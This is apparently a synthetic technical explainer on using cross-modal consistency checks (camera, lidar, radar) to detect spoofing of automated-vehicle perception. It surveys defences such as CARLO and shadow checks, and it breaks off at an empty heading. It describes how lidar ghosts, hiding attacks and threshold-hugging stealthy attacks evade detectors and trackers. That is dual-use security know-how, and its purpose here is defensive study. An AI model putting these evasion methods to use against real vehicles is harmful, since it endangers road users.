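# Cross-modal consistency checking as an attack detector for vehicle perception

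## Sensors, fusion and what a consistency check compares

Cross-modal consistency checking is a method for detecting attacks on an automated vehicle's perception system, the software that turns sensor readings into a list of nearby cars, people and obstacles. Most such vehicles carry cameras, lidars (laser scanners) and radars, which measure the same road by different physical means. A consistency check raises an alarm when readings that should describe one scene contradict each other or physics, and it is cross-modal when the readings come from different kinds of sensor. The method rests on the assumption that an attacker who feeds false signals to one sensor will seldom manage to falsify the others to match. How much protection it gives depends first on which quantities the sensors measure in common, and there are fewer of these than one might expect.

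### What each sensor measures

A camera records light and colour as a flat image. A neural network draws boxes around the objects in the image and gives each box a class (car, pedestrian) and a confidence score. A box's position in the image determines the object's bearing well but its distance hardly at all. An object of width $W$ at distance $Z$ has width $w = fW/Z$ in the image, where $f$ is the focal length, so a car at 30 metres and a half-size picture of a car at 15 metres cover the same pixels. One box therefore determines only a frustum, the widening volume of space that projects onto it, and the object could be anywhere inside.

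A lidar sends laser pulses in known directions and times the echoes. An echo that returns after time $t$ came from a distance $ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light, and each echo becomes one point in a three-dimensional point cloud. The roof scanner described in *Vision meets Robotics* (Geiger, Lenz and colleagues) collects about 120,000 points per turn at ten turns a second, with a distance accuracy of 2 centimetres. Lidar does not record colour and cannot be used to read signs. Its points also thin out quickly with distance. In *nuScenes* (Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues, 2019), a labelled object has up to 12,000 points at 3 metres and up to 100 at 80 metres.

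Radar measures range with radio waves, as lidar does with light, and it also measures how fast the range changes between successive waves. This gives the radial speed (towards or away from the vehicle), which is almost zero for a pedestrian crossing the road at right angles. Radar is weaker at measuring angle. *Radars for Autonomous Driving* (Srivastav and Mandal, 2023) lists a resolution of 4 degrees for the near-range mode of older automotive radars, against 0.1 degrees for a spinning lidar. At 50 metres, these angles span 3.5 metres, roughly a traffic lane, and 9 centimetres. The older radars also do not measure height. However, radar works through fog that scatters laser light, and it often detects vehicles hidden behind others. Nearby surfaces reflect its waves like mirrors, which adds false echoes.

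Two sensors can contradict each other only about something that both of them measure, directly or by inference. Lidar and radar share range. Radar measures speed in one frame, whereas lidar software has to work it out from several scans. Camera and lidar share bearing and outline, and to compare them the software has to carry each lidar point $x$ over into the image:

$$y = P \, R \, T \, x$$

Here $T$ shifts the point from the lidar's position to the camera's, $R$ corrects for the camera's orientation, and $P$ projects the result onto the pixel $y$. The projection cannot be reversed, because all the points along a line from the camera land on the same pixel. A false lidar object in front of or behind a real car, inside the same frustum, therefore does not contradict the image.

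### From detections to tracks, and two ways to fuse

Each frame yields a new set of boxes, and a tracker links them over time. For every known object, it keeps an estimated position and velocity, predicts where the object should be in the next frame, matches the prediction to a new detection, and corrects the estimate. Trackers commonly use a Kalman filter, which weights the prediction and the measurement by how uncertain each is. Downstream software uses the tracks to predict where objects will go and to plan the vehicle's path. Because trackers tolerate an occasional missed detection and correct brief faults, an attacker usually has to sustain a deception over many frames, as *SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) stresses. SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey in security research.

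Somewhere along this chain the sensors have to come together. In late fusion each sensor has its own detector, and the software merges the finished boxes. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK*, a second survey of that kind, give a typical matching rule: project the lidar box $b_L$ into the image and pair it with the camera box $b_C$ if

$$\mathrm{IoU}(\mathrm{Proj}(b_L), b_C) > \tau$$

where IoU, intersection over union, is the area the two boxes share divided by the area they cover together, and $\tau$ is a threshold. In early fusion the data meet before any detector has run. One network receives image and lidar features side by side and produces one list of objects. Usage varies here. The review *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025) defines early fusion as the combining of raw data, while *3D Point Cloud Processing and Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2020) applies the term to the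 joining of extracted features, which may happen partway through the network.

Srivastav and Mandal write that developers adopted late fusion first because it was easy to build and let them upgrade one sensor's model at a time. But a faint signal in each of two sensors can fall below both detectors' thresholds and be discarded before the results are merged. Early fusion keeps this evidence, but late fusion is better suited to a consistency check because it produces separate lists of objects to compare. Early fusion produces only one list, so a checker must go back to the raw data or run extra single-sensor detectors alongside.

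### Ghosts and hidden cars

Spoofing means feeding a sensor false signals so that it reports something that is not there or misses something that is. For example, a self-driving vehicle is travelling at 50 kilometres per hour down a straight city street in daylight, with the lane ahead empty. Someone on the pavement aims a laser at its lidar and times the pulses so that the point cloud contains a ghost object, in this case the rear of a stationary car 30 metres ahead. The vehicle would cover that distance in a little over two seconds, or about twenty scans of a lidar that turns ten times a second. If the software accepts the ghost object, the vehicle brakes hard, and the driver behind may run into it.

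In a hiding attack, a real broken-down car stands in the lane 30 metres ahead, and the attacker uses a laser to overwrite or mask its lidar echoes so that its points vanish from the point cloud. The likely result is a collision at speed. The camera image is accurate in both attacks. It shows empty asphalt when the lidar shows a car, or a car when the lidar shows nothing.

Attackers can also use printed patches and projected light against cameras, imitated waveforms against radars, and shaped objects that confuse camera and lidar together. Zhang and colleagues analyze the fake lead vehicle in detail. A fake vehicle close enough to force immediate hard braking is difficult to produce, because the hardware limits how many false points an attacker can place and over what angle. They consider a moving fake vehicle at middle distance more feasible. The target vehicle's own prediction software extends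 the false track into a near collision, and its planner brakes.

### Fusion settles a conflict, a check reports it

Fusion has to produce one answer, whatever it receives. Suppose a lidar places a car at $z_L = 30$ metres with a standard error $\sigma_L$ of 0.1 metres, and a radar places it at $z_R = 38$ metres with a standard error $\sigma_R$ of 0.5. (The numbers are invented for illustration.) The textbook way to combine them weights each reading by the inverse of its variance:

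$$\hat z = \frac{z_L/\sigma_L^2 + z_R/\sigma_R^2}{1/\sigma_L^2 + 1/\sigma_R^2} \approx 30.3 \text{ metres}$$

The formula also gives the fused value a standard error just under 0.1 metres, smaller than that of either sensor alone. An eight-metre contradiction has gone in and a confident number has come out. A consistency check on the same two readings computes how far apart they lie relative to their combined uncertainty:

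$$d = \frac{|z_L - z_R|}{\sqrt{\sigma_L^2 + \sigma_R^2}} \approx 15.7$$

Ordinary measurement errors of the stated size would almost never produce a value like that. The result means that no single position fits both readings, but it does not show which sensor is wrong or that anyone has attacked it. Many trackers include a simple check of this kind, a gate that discards measurements too far from the predicted position, but it normally does so without a warning.

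Fusion that votes on whether an object exists has the same problem. If the software accepts an object that either sensor reports, the ghost on the city street gets through. If it requires both sensors to report the object, it rejects the ghost, but an attacker can then hide a real car by silencing one sensor. Fusion does make single-sensor attacks harder, as Zhang and colleagues note, but there is little evidence of how much harder. Of 59 attacks on object detection or localisation in their survey, researchers had evaluated only 4 against a system with fusion.

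### Four families of check

Surveys group the proposed defences differently. Zhang and colleagues put spatial, temporal and contextual checks under one heading. *ADoPT* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2023) separates defences that use physical principles from those that use consistency over time. Sorting the checks by the two things each one compares gives four families.

Lidar data can also be checked against its own geometry. A beam that returns from a point must have crossed free space to reach it, and the region behind a solid object, its shadow, should contain no points. On the city street, the lidar may still receive echoes from the asphalt beyond 30 metres, along beams that pass through the ghost. Cho and colleagues describe CARLO, which measures free and occluded space in the frustum of each detected box, and Shadow-Catcher, which examines the shadow. These checks need only one sensor,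 so they are not cross-modal, although they often serve the same purpose.

One kind of check compares two sensors. Software projects the ghost's box into the image and finds no car there, or finds a car in the image but no lidar points in its frustum. Sensors that are not under attack can fail this test too. Caesar and colleagues dropped box overlap as the matching rule for their benchmark partly because a pedestrian's box is so small that a slight position error leaves no overlap with the true box. A consistency check that uses overlap has the same problem. An attacker who falsifies both sensors in step produces no mismatch to detect. In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026), simulated camera and lidar fakes aligned in this way deceived a perception model in 85.5% of attempts on 400 recorded scenes. The test used no attack hardware.

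**Object against plausible motion.** This check tests whether an object moves as its kind of object can. PercepGuard, another of the defences that Cho and colleagues summarise, tests whether the movement of a box in the camera image fits its label. If an attacker disguises a car as a person, the box is labelled as a person but still moves like a car. Motion may also expose the ghost on the street. If the attacker's pulses always arrive with the same delay, the ghost stays 30 metres ahead of the moving vehicle and matches every change in the vehicle's speed, which a stationary car would not do.

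Some checks compare the current scan with earlier ones, because a real car cannot appear in an open lane between two scans a tenth of a second apart. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) proposed a check called 3D-TC2, which compares the objects detected now with those expected from earlier motion. ADoPT compares points instead of boxes. It moves the points of past scans forward to the present and flags any cluster in the new scan that has no counterpart among them. Both kinds of check have to allow for real cars that emerge from behind lorries.

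### How researchers score a check

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the vehicle's software accepts the false result. It depends on the attack and the object detector, and can be measured without a consistency check. Cho and colleagues report rates of 96 to 97% for fakes of up to 200 injected points and under 21% for fakes of up to 64.

The other measures describe the check. Let TP be the number of attacks it flags, FN the number of attacks it misses, FP the number of genuine cases it flags, and TN the number of genuine cases it does not flag.

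$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}$$

A "case" may be an object or a whole frame, and some authors count false alarms per hour of driving instead, so a false alarm rate is hard to interpret without its unit. A detection rate is even less informative without the false alarm rate. When Cho and colleagues ran CARLO on nuScenes recordings, it flagged 48.0% of the frames that held a dense fake car and 47.2% of the unaltered frames, so its performance was about chance. However, CARLO's designers built it for sparser fakes, and Cho and colleagues developed a rival method. Papers on object detectors use the same formulas but call the detection rate "recall", and their true positives are real cars correctly found, not attacks.

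Nearly every check computes a score, such as $d$ above, and raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed attacks, and reducing both requires a better score. Radars make the same tradeoff in their signal processing. They keep an echo only if it exceeds the surrounding noise by a set factor, which engineers choose to get the false alarm rate they want, so they discard weak echoes from real objects along with the noise.

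Precision depends on how common attacks are. Cho and colleagues report that ADoPT has a per-frame detection rate above 85% and a per-frame false alarm rate below 10%. Suppose those limits are the actual rates, and the city-street attack occupies 20 of the 36,000 frames recorded in an hour at ten scans a second. The check then flags 17 attacked frames and about 3,600 unattacked ones, a precision of less than half of one percent. Requiring several flagged frames in a row would raise precision, but by less if a single lorry can trigger false alarms for seconds at a time.

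### KITTI and nuScenes

Most of the published experiments use recorded data, often from two public datasets, KITTI and nuScenes. Researchers recorded KITTI from a station wagon they drove around Karlsruhe, and Geiger, Lenz and Urtasun built its benchmarks in *Are we ready for Autonomous Driving?*. The company nuTonomy made nuScenes.

| | KITTI | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions | Karlsruhe, daytime, autumn 2011 | Boston and Singapore; 19.4% of labelled frames in rain, 11.6% at night |
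| Cameras | 4, facing forward | 6, all round |
| Lidar | 64 beams, 10 turns a second | 32 beams, 20 turns a second |
| Radar | none | 5 |
| Labels | over 200,000 3D boxes, only where the camera's view reaches | 1.4 million 3D boxes in 23 classes, all round, twice a second |

The differences between KITTI and nuScenes limit what researchers can test on each. They can't use KITTI to test a radar check or to learn how a camera check behaves after dark. nuScenes has radar and bad weather, but its makers hand-picked its 1,000 scenes of 20 seconds for dense traffic, rare objects and dangerous situations, so a false alarm rate measured on it is not the rate to expect on an ordinary commute. According to the survey *Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2021), 700 of the scenes are usually used for training, 150 for validation and 150 for testing. Both teams triggered the cameras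 as the lidar swept past the cameras' field of view, but the nuScenes cameras take 12 images a second while the lidar makes 20 scans, so some scans have no matching image.

Neither dataset contains an attack, so researchers add false points to the recordings in software, as Cho and colleagues did for 355 frames from the nuScenes validation scenes. The spoofed frames in these experiments therefore simulate what an attacker's hardware would produce.

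## What geometry and physics let a check conclude

The four families of check compare different things, but they all raise an alarm if no real scene could have produced the readings. Stating this rule exactly shows which false signals a check can expose in principle and which it can expose only by using another sensor.

Let $s$ be a complete scene, meaning the position, shape and motion of every object nearby over the period in question, together with the vehicle's own motion. Let $S$ be the set of scenes that physics allows. If scene $s$ were real, sensor $i$ would return the reading $h_i(s)$, apart from noise. Write $y_i$ for the reading it actually returned and $\varepsilon_i$ for the largest error the designer will put down to noise. An ideal check raises an alarm when

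$$\text{no } s \in S \text{ satisfies } |y_i - h_i(s)| \le \varepsilon_i \text{ for every sensor } i.$$

No vehicle can search every possible scene ten times a second, so practical checks test only a few conditions that every real scene must meet. A forgery that no real scene could produce can still pass if it meets those conditions.

### Forgeries that fit a possible scene

Suppose the lane is empty, but an attacker alters every sensor's readings to match exactly what the vehicle would have recorded with a stopped car 30 metres ahead. A check computes its answer from the readings, so if it raises an alarm over the forgery, it also raises one when a real car produces the same readings. This is true whether the check is a formula or a neural network.

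Pasqualetti, Dörfler and Bullo (2011), in *Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Networks*, gave the argument a formal statement for electricity grids. They write $y(x,u,t)$ for the measurements at time $t$ when the system starts in state $x$ and the attacker adds the signal $u$. An attack is undetectable if there are two starting states $x_1$ and $x_2$ with

$$y(x_1,u,t) = y(x_2,0,t) \quad \text{at every time } t,$$

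so that the attacked system gives the same measurements as an untouched one that started elsewhere. Their model is linear and free of noise, and their attacker knows everything about the system. Someone with a laser on the pavement knows far less and has no control over the vehicle's cameras. The definition therefore marks the most that a check could achieve, and it leaves open how often a real attacker gets that far.

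A check that treats each moment separately passes any attack whose readings fit some state at each moment, even if no system could move from one of those states to the next. A check over time requires one continuous history that explains all the readings. On a standard test grid with 14 nodes, four corrupted measurements can be enough to evade a single-moment check. The check over time that Pasqualetti and colleagues propose always detects corrupted measurements, provided it has one exact reading of a voltage angle or generator angle. *Attack Detection and Identification in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2012), a more general paper by the same three authors, concludes that attacks are much harder to hide from monitors that use the system's dynamics. It also shows that a monitor gains nothing further against an all-knowing attacker by injecting its own test signals.

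A check has to compare several scans to detect a ghost car that jumps from 30 metres to 22 and back, because a real car could be at either distance but could not move that way. If the ghost moves as a real car would and every sensor being compared records it, only a reading that the attacker has not falsified can expose it.

### The noise tolerance

Since honest sensors make errors, $\varepsilon_i$ cannot be zero, and an attacker can exploit whatever error it allows. The lidar and radar in the previous section's numerical example have errors that combine to a standard error of 0.51 metres. Suppose the check compares their ranges to one car ten times a second and raises an alarm beyond three standard errors. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the check raises about 97 false alarms an hour, and an attacker can shift one sensor's range by up to 1.5 metres without raising an alarm in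 most comparisons. With a limit of five standard errors, false alarms fall to about one in two days of continuous tracking, but the attacker can shift the range by up to 2.5 metres. Real errors take extreme values more often than a normal distribution predicts, so false alarms would be more frequent than these figures. *Resilient Supervisory Control of Autonomous Intersections in the Presence of Sensor Attacks* (2016) describes the same tradeoff for software that directs automated vehicles through a junction.

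An attacker who keeps every reading inside the threshold may still leave a trace, because a detector tuned to a certain false alarm rate normally raises occasional alarms but raises none during such an attack. *A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) calls these "zero-alarm" attacks and says an operator might notice the missing alarms. It contrasts them with "hidden" attacks, which exceed the threshold exactly as often as noise does when there is no attack.

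How much harm can an attacker do inside the threshold? Stafström, Arnström and colleagues (2026), in *Peak Bounds for the Estimation Error under Sensor Attacks*, studied a system that estimates its state from measurements and raises an alarm when a measurement differs from its prediction by more than $\nu$. The attacker replaces all the measurements and keeps the difference at or below $\nu$. The estimation error then stays within

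$$G_d\,\varepsilon_d + G_a\,\nu,$$

where $\varepsilon_d$ is the size of the natural disturbances and $G_d$ and $G_a$ are constants that measure how strongly the system amplifies the disturbances and the attacker's signal. The attacker's share grows in proportion to the threshold. If the designer sets $\nu$ just high enough to rule out false alarms, this bound is never smaller than the bound for honest operation, and the two are equal only under a condition that rarely holds. Stafström and colleagues infer that a designer who wants a guarantee that an attack does no more harm than ordinary noise has to accept some false alarms.

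That result assumes a stable system, where errors die away unless something renews them. In an unstable system, the attacker can make the error grow without limit. A tracker that assumes constant velocity has the same weakness, because nothing in its model pulls a wrong speed back towards the right one. In an invented example, a tracker accepts measurements up to 0.5 metres from its prediction. At each scan, it corrects its position estimate by half the difference and its speed estimate by a tenth of the difference divided by the time between scans. An attacker who controls every measurement of a lead car places each one 0.5 metres closer than the tracker predicts. After 20 scans, or two seconds, the track is 14.5 metres too close and its speed is wrong by 10 metres per second, though no measurement has exceeded the tolerance. The lead car appears to have braked at 5 metres per second squared,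 as real cars do every day.

### Beams cross only free space

Each lidar point marks the nearest solid surface along its beam. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2020) draw two rules from this in *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving*. If a nearby car returns only a few points, something in front must be hiding the rest of the car. A solid car stops the beams that hit it, so the lidar should find almost no points inside or behind it.

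A ghost breaks these rules because the attacker does not control every beam. A lidar in its usual mode keeps only the strongest echo on each beam, so a false point replaces the real one and contradicts nothing by itself. But according to Sun and colleagues, a real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 points across roughly 15 degrees, while their spoofing equipment could place at most 200 points within 10 degrees. Because of this limit, called the point budget, the remaining beams still reach the road behind the ghost.

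Even a sound physical rule needs a tolerance, because a detector draws its boxes imprecisely and a box around a car also encloses some air. Sun and colleagues measured the fraction of a box's volume that the beams had crossed, and this clearly separated real cars from fake ones even after allowing for detector error. They also tried a faster measure, the share of points in the frustum that lie behind the box. It separated the two groups when the boxes were exact, but the groups overlapped when the boxes were imprecise, because points from the road surface were counted.

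The rule also weakens with distance, because fewer beams hit a distant car. Hau, Demetriou and colleagues (2020), in *Shadow-Catcher*, counted the points on labelled cars in KITTI and found an average of 2,040 at 5 to 10 metres, 405 at 15 to 20 metres and 117 at 25 to 30 metres, where a budget of 200 points exceeds the average for a real car. The limit on angle stops mattering at about 10 metres, beyond which a car 1.8 metres wide fits within 10 degrees. The ghost on the city street, 30 metres ahead, can therefore have as many points as a real car, and there are few other beams to contradict it. Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, make the same geometric point about checks that count beams passing through a box.

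### Solid objects cast shadows

Similar triangles determine how long the shadow region behind an object is. Put the lidar at height $H$ and let the object have height $h$, with its far edge at distance $d$. The lowest beam that clears the object descends $H-h$ over the distance $d$, and must descend a further $h$ to reach the road, so the shadow has length

$$l = \frac{d\,h}{H-h}.$$

On a flat road, a car 1.5 metres tall whose far edge is 8 metres from a lidar 1.73 metres above the ground casts a lidar shadow about 52 metres long behind it ($8 \times 1.5 / 0.23$).

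The formula is very sensitive to the object's height when that height is close to the sensor's. If the software takes the car's height to be 1.4 metres, the shadow shrinks to 34 metres, and at 1.6 metres it grows to 98. When $h = H$, the denominator is zero. The beam that clears the top runs level and never reaches a flat road, so the shadow extends to the limit of the lidar's range. For a van or lorry taller than the sensor, the beam rises and the formula gives a meaningless negative length. Hau and colleagues therefore set a maximum length to reflect the lidar's finite range. The far end of a long shadow is poor evidence anyway, because the lidar returns few points from the road at that distance even when nothing blocks it.

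Real objects nearly always have shadows in the data. Hau and colleagues marked shadows by hand in 120 KITTI scenes and found one for 597 of 607 objects, or 98.3%. They could not clearly assign a shadow to the other 10 because of where those objects stood, for example a person directly in front of a car. Real shadows are not perfectly empty, because taller objects behind them and small errors in the estimated outline can put points into the region. Hau and colleagues write that a rule requiring a completely empty shadow would often flag real objects as ghosts, so they compute a score that gives less weight to stray points near the edges and compare it with a threshold.

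An attacker can forge a shadow too. Each false point replaces the road echo that its beam would otherwise have returned, so 200 false points can remove up to 200 road points. Hau and colleagues compared this with the density of road points in KITTI, where a patch 2 metres square holds 859 points on average at 5 to 10 metres and 196 at 15 to 20 metres. They consider their check reliable within 10 metres and concede, in line with the undetectability argument, that no defence would work against an attacker who could match the lidar's full point density.

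### Speeds, accelerations and sizes

A radar obtains range from an echo's delay and radial speed from its change in frequency, the Doppler shift. Both describe one moving object, so the speed must equal the rate at which the range changes:

$$\left|\frac{r(t+T) - r(t)}{T} - v_{\text{Doppler}}\right| \le \varepsilon$$

where $r$ is the range, $T$ the time between two measurements and $v_{\text{Doppler}}$ the radial speed, negative when the object approaches. At 50 kilometres per hour, a vehicle closes on a stationary car at 13.9 metres per second, and the range should fall by 1.39 metres every tenth of a second. If an attacker's radar echo has the right sequence of delays but the frequency of an object at constant distance, the two sides differ by 13.9 metres per second.

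The check becomes more precise as the time between range measurements increases. With a range error of 0.5 metres, two measurements a tenth of a second apart give the rate of change of range with an error of about 7 metres per second. Taking them a second apart reduces the error to 0.7 metres per second, but the vehicle covers nearly half the distance to the ghost in that time. Doppler also puts almost no constraint on the motion of an object crossing the road.

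Tyres limit how hard a car can accelerate, brake or turn to roughly 10 metres per second squared on dry asphalt. Unless something had hidden it, a car that appears in the middle of an open lane between two scans would have had to enter from the side. To move 5 metres in a tenth of a second, it would have to average 180 kilometres per hour and then stop dead, which its tyres could not do. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone, 2022) gives two related examples of tests over time. An obstacle should not vanish unless it leaves the sensor's field of view, and the vehicle's estimate of its own position should not change too much from one moment to the next.

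Size limits depend on the label, since a width too large for a car may be plausible for a lorry. They matter most in comparisons with a camera image, where a large, distant object can look the same size as a smaller, closer one.

### Depth in a camera image

Suppose a check compares camera and lidar by projecting the lidar's box into the image and requiring an overlap (intersection over union) of at least $\tau$ with the camera's box. A real car stands at distance $Z_0$, and an attacker makes the lidar report a car of the same size at distance $Z$ in the same direction. Width and height in the image both fall as $1/Z$. If the two boxes share a centre, the smaller lies inside the larger, and the overlap is the ratio of their areas:

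$$\mathrm{IoU} = \left(\frac{Z_0}{Z}\right)^2 \text{ for } Z \ge Z_0, \qquad \mathrm{IoU} = \left(\frac{Z}{Z_0}\right)^2 \text{ for } Z < Z_0$$

The check passes any distance between $Z_0\sqrt{\tau}$ and $Z_0/\sqrt{\tau}$. For a car at 20 metres and a threshold of 0.5, that range is about 14 to 28 metres. A vehicle travelling at 50 kilometres per hour covers the 14-metre difference in about a second. Raising the threshold to 0.7 narrows the range to about 17 to 24 metres, but small errors in the boxes then cause more false alarms.

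The boxes of cars on a road are not exactly concentric, because a more distant car meets the road higher in the image. This changes the interval only slightly, to about 14.6 to 27.5 metres for a camera 1.65 metres above a flat road and a car 1.5 metres tall and 1.8 metres wide. The attacker's choice of size for the false car has a larger effect. If its width can be anywhere from 1.6 to 2.1 metres, with the height in proportion, the interval for concentric boxes widens to about 13 to 33 metres. With no limit on size, the false car could be at any distance and still match the image perfectly.

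Hallyburton and colleagues' frustum attack exploits this ambiguity by placing false points along the camera's line of sight to a real car. Such an attack needs a real object in the camera's view, and the ghost on the empty city street has none.

### Which sensor is wrong

Antonante and colleagues examine what software can infer by comparing the obstacles from a lidar detector with those from a camera detector. If the test fails, one or both detectors are wrong, or the test has given a false alarm. If it passes, both detectors may still have missed the same obstacle. On the city street, if the lidar reports a car and the camera shows none, the car could be a ghost or a real one that the camera's neural network missed.

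With a third channel, software can compare three pairs. Assume that radar also detects cars and that the comparisons are reliable:

| What is wrong | Lidar and camera | Lidar and radar | Camera and radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | agree | agree | agree |
| Lidar | conflict | conflict | agree |
| Camera | conflict | agree | conflict |
| Radar | agree | conflict | conflict |
| Lidar and radar, falsified alike | conflict | agree | conflict |

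A single fault produces a distinct pattern, so the software can identify the faulty sensor. But if an attacker falsifies lidar and radar in step, the pattern is the same as for a faulty camera, and a majority vote discards the only honest reading. Antonante and colleagues adapt a general result from the diagnosis of multiprocessor computers. When tests compare components in pairs, and faulty components may agree with one another, the number of faults $\kappa$ that the software can be certain of identifying among $N$ components satisfies

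$$\kappa \le \frac{N-1}{2}.$$

Comparing two components cannot identify which one is faulty. Three components are enough to identify one faulty component, and five are needed to identify two. If half of the components fail in the same way, they form a group as large as the working half, and comparisons cannot distinguish the two groups. The software must also compare enough of the pairs to identify the faults. An earlier paper, *Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (2020), gives an example in which it can identify the faulty module only when there is just one.

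These guarantees assume tests that never raise a false alarm. With realistic tests, any pattern of results can occur by chance, so Antonante and colleagues instead estimate how many faults the software will identify wrongly. Repeating the tests over time cannot make identification worse, and in their experiments it helped slightly.

Even a correct identification does not prove an attack. The model of Pasqualetti and colleagues represents a broken sensor and a falsified one as the same unknown signal, and an attacker can imitate any failure. The problem also arises within a single lidar, where points behind a detected car may be real road behind a fake car or false points that an attacker has placed behind a real car.

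A third channel can settle a disagreement between two others only if it measures the quantity in dispute. In the earlier example, the lidar placed a car at 30 metres and the radar placed it at 38. A camera cannot show which is right. With an overlap threshold of 0.5, an image of a car at 30 metres is compatible with any distance from 21 to 42 metres, and an image of a car at 38 metres with any distance from 27 to 54. The camera's box therefore agrees with both sensors whichever is right, so the vehicle has only two range measurements and cannot identify the faulty one. It would need another sensor that measures range, such as a second lidar or a pair of cameras that work out depth from their different viewpoints.

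## Dataset tests of lidar occlusion and shadow checks

Sun and colleagues implemented the free-space rule in a program called CARLO, and Hau and colleagues implemented the shadow rule in one called Shadow-Catcher. Both programs check the boxes that an object detector has already drawn. Each team tested its program by adding false points to KITTI scans in software, within the budget of 200 points and 10 degrees.

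### Why detectors accept a sparse car

A real car 5 to 8 metres ahead returns about 2,000 lidar points, so a cluster of 60 points at that distance should be implausible as a car. Neural networks still detect it as one because their training data contain many real cars with as few points. Those cars are far away or half hidden behind other cars, and a useful object detector has to find them.

Sun and colleagues tested whether detectors still report a car when such a cluster is in the wrong place. They took 100 KITTI scans that each contained a partly hidden car, moved the car's points to an open spot 5 to 8 metres ahead, and ran three detectors on the result: Apollo 5.0, from Baidu's driving software, and the published models PointPillars and PointRCNN. All three detected every moved car, and their confidence scores almost never changed by more than 10%. The result was the same for cars moved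 in from beyond 30 metres. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the networks' response to local patterns of points. The networks learn to draw a full box around the visible part of a car, but not that something in front must account for the missing part.

Sun and colleagues collected 100 small point clusters from hidden cars in KITTI, rendered another 100 from a computer model of a car, and pasted the clusters in front of the vehicle in about 15,000 scans. With more than 60 points, the attack success rate exceeded 80% on all three detectors, and beyond 80 points it levelled off at about 85%. One cluster of 38 points, less than 5 degrees wide, deceived all three. The attacker does not need to know which detector the vehicle uses.

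Training detectors on scans that contain fake cars does not prevent these attacks. When Sun and colleagues added two fake cars to every training scan, the success rate of 60-point attacks fell only from 83.6% to 70.1% on PointPillars and from 88.3% to 79.7% on PointRCNN. Both detectors also became more than 10% worse at finding the real cars that KITTI classes as hard, which are mostly occluded. Real and fake cars can both appear as sparse clusters of points, so telling them apart requires looking at their surroundings.

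### CARLO

CARLO examines those surroundings. It divides the detected box into cells 25 centimetres on a side, about 690 of them for an ordinary car. It follows each beam from the lidar to its echo and marks every cell that the beam crosses as free. The free-space ratio is

$$f = \frac{\text{free cells in the box}}{\text{all cells in the box}}.$$

Because solid objects stop the beams, the ratio $f$ is low for a real car and high for a ghost. Sun and colleagues measured it on real cars in KITTI's training scans and on 600 simulated ghosts, and set the threshold midway between the two groups. The calculation takes about 100 milliseconds per car on a desktop processor, as long as a full turn of the lidar, so checking a dozen cars on a street one at a time would take about 12 turns.

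A faster measure, the laser-penetration ratio, only counts points. In the frustum of the detected box, let $N_{\text{before}}$, $N_{\text{inside}}$ and $N_{\text{behind}}$ be the numbers of points in front of the box, within it and beyond it. Then

$$g = \frac{N_{\text{behind}}}{N_{\text{before}} + N_{\text{inside}} + N_{\text{behind}}}.$$

If 2,000 beams point at the box, and 200 of them carry false points while the other 1,800 return echoes from beyond it, $g$ is 0.9. Computing $g$ takes about 5 milliseconds per box on a graphics card, but its values for real and fake cars overlap.

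CARLO therefore works in two stages. It first accepts any box whose $g$ is lower than that of every ghost in the calibration data, and rejects any box whose $g$ is higher than that of every real car there. Only the boxes in between go on to the slower free-space test. CARLO takes about 8.5 milliseconds per car on average, which implies that only about one box in 30 reaches the second stage.

With CARLO, the attack success rate for the largest clusters fell from more than 95% to below 9.5%, and the average over all cluster sizes was about 5.5%. The remaining attacks succeeded when the detector drew a poor box around the ghost, which moved the ratios into the range of real cars. Precision was at least 99.5%, but it would be far lower on real roads, where ghosts are rare. The real cars that CARLO wrongly rejected were all at least 40 metres away. The detectors' accuracy rose slightly because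 CARLO also removed some of their ordinary mistakes, such as a flower bed that one of them had taken for a car.

They also tried to defeat their own check. An attacker who knows how CARLO works might aim for a smaller box, which would fit more tightly around the false points and contain less empty air. They searched for the rotation $\theta$ and shift $\tau$ of the false cluster that minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta,\tau) + \lambda V(\theta,\tau),$$

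where $\mathcal{L}$ is low when the detector is confident that it sees a car, $V$ is the volume of the box and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. The attack failed, because moving the cluster as a whole hardly changes the size of the box. This is a narrow test. The attacker could adjust only two numbers, and could not rearrange individual points, and the only target was Apollo 5.0. Sun and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may follow.

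CARLO has a more serious weakness at longer distances. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and confirmed that it works against ghosts 5 to 8 metres ahead. At 30 metres, the distance of the ghost on the city street, it separated real cars from fakes made of 200 false points hardly better than guessing. They add that a ghost that starts 40 metres away and approaches can pass CARLO for many frames, so the vehicle may already be tracking it as a car on a collision course before the check becomes effective. Their frustum attack also evades CARLO.

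### Building occlusion into the detector

Sun and colleagues also designed a detector that learns about occlusion from the front view, an image as seen from the lidar with one pixel for each beam direction. In this view a hidden car appears next to the object that hides it, while the few points of a ghost are scattered among echoes from the road. Earlier detectors had combined the front view with a view from above or a three-dimensional one, but the two that Sun and colleagues rebuilt were as easy to deceive as PointPillars alone. Both lost little accuracy when the team blanked out the front-view data, so they had been relying on the other view.

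Sequential view fusion is an alternative that makes it hard for the detector to ignore the front view. One network first examines that view and gives each point a probability of belonging to a vehicle. The software adds this score to the point's data, and an ordinary detector retrained on such data draws the boxes. The average attack success rate fell to about 2.3%. Accuracy on cars of moderate difficulty in KITTI fell from 76.9% to 74.1% for PointPillars and from 78.6% to 76.6% for PointRCNN. An attack aimed at the new network raised the average score of the false points to no more than 0.2, compared with about 0.73 for real vehicles.

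This method keeps a ghost from becoming a detection but raises no alarm, so the attempted attack goes unnoticed. The developer also has to retrain and revalidate every detector, whereas CARLO can be added to an existing one.

### Shadow-Catcher

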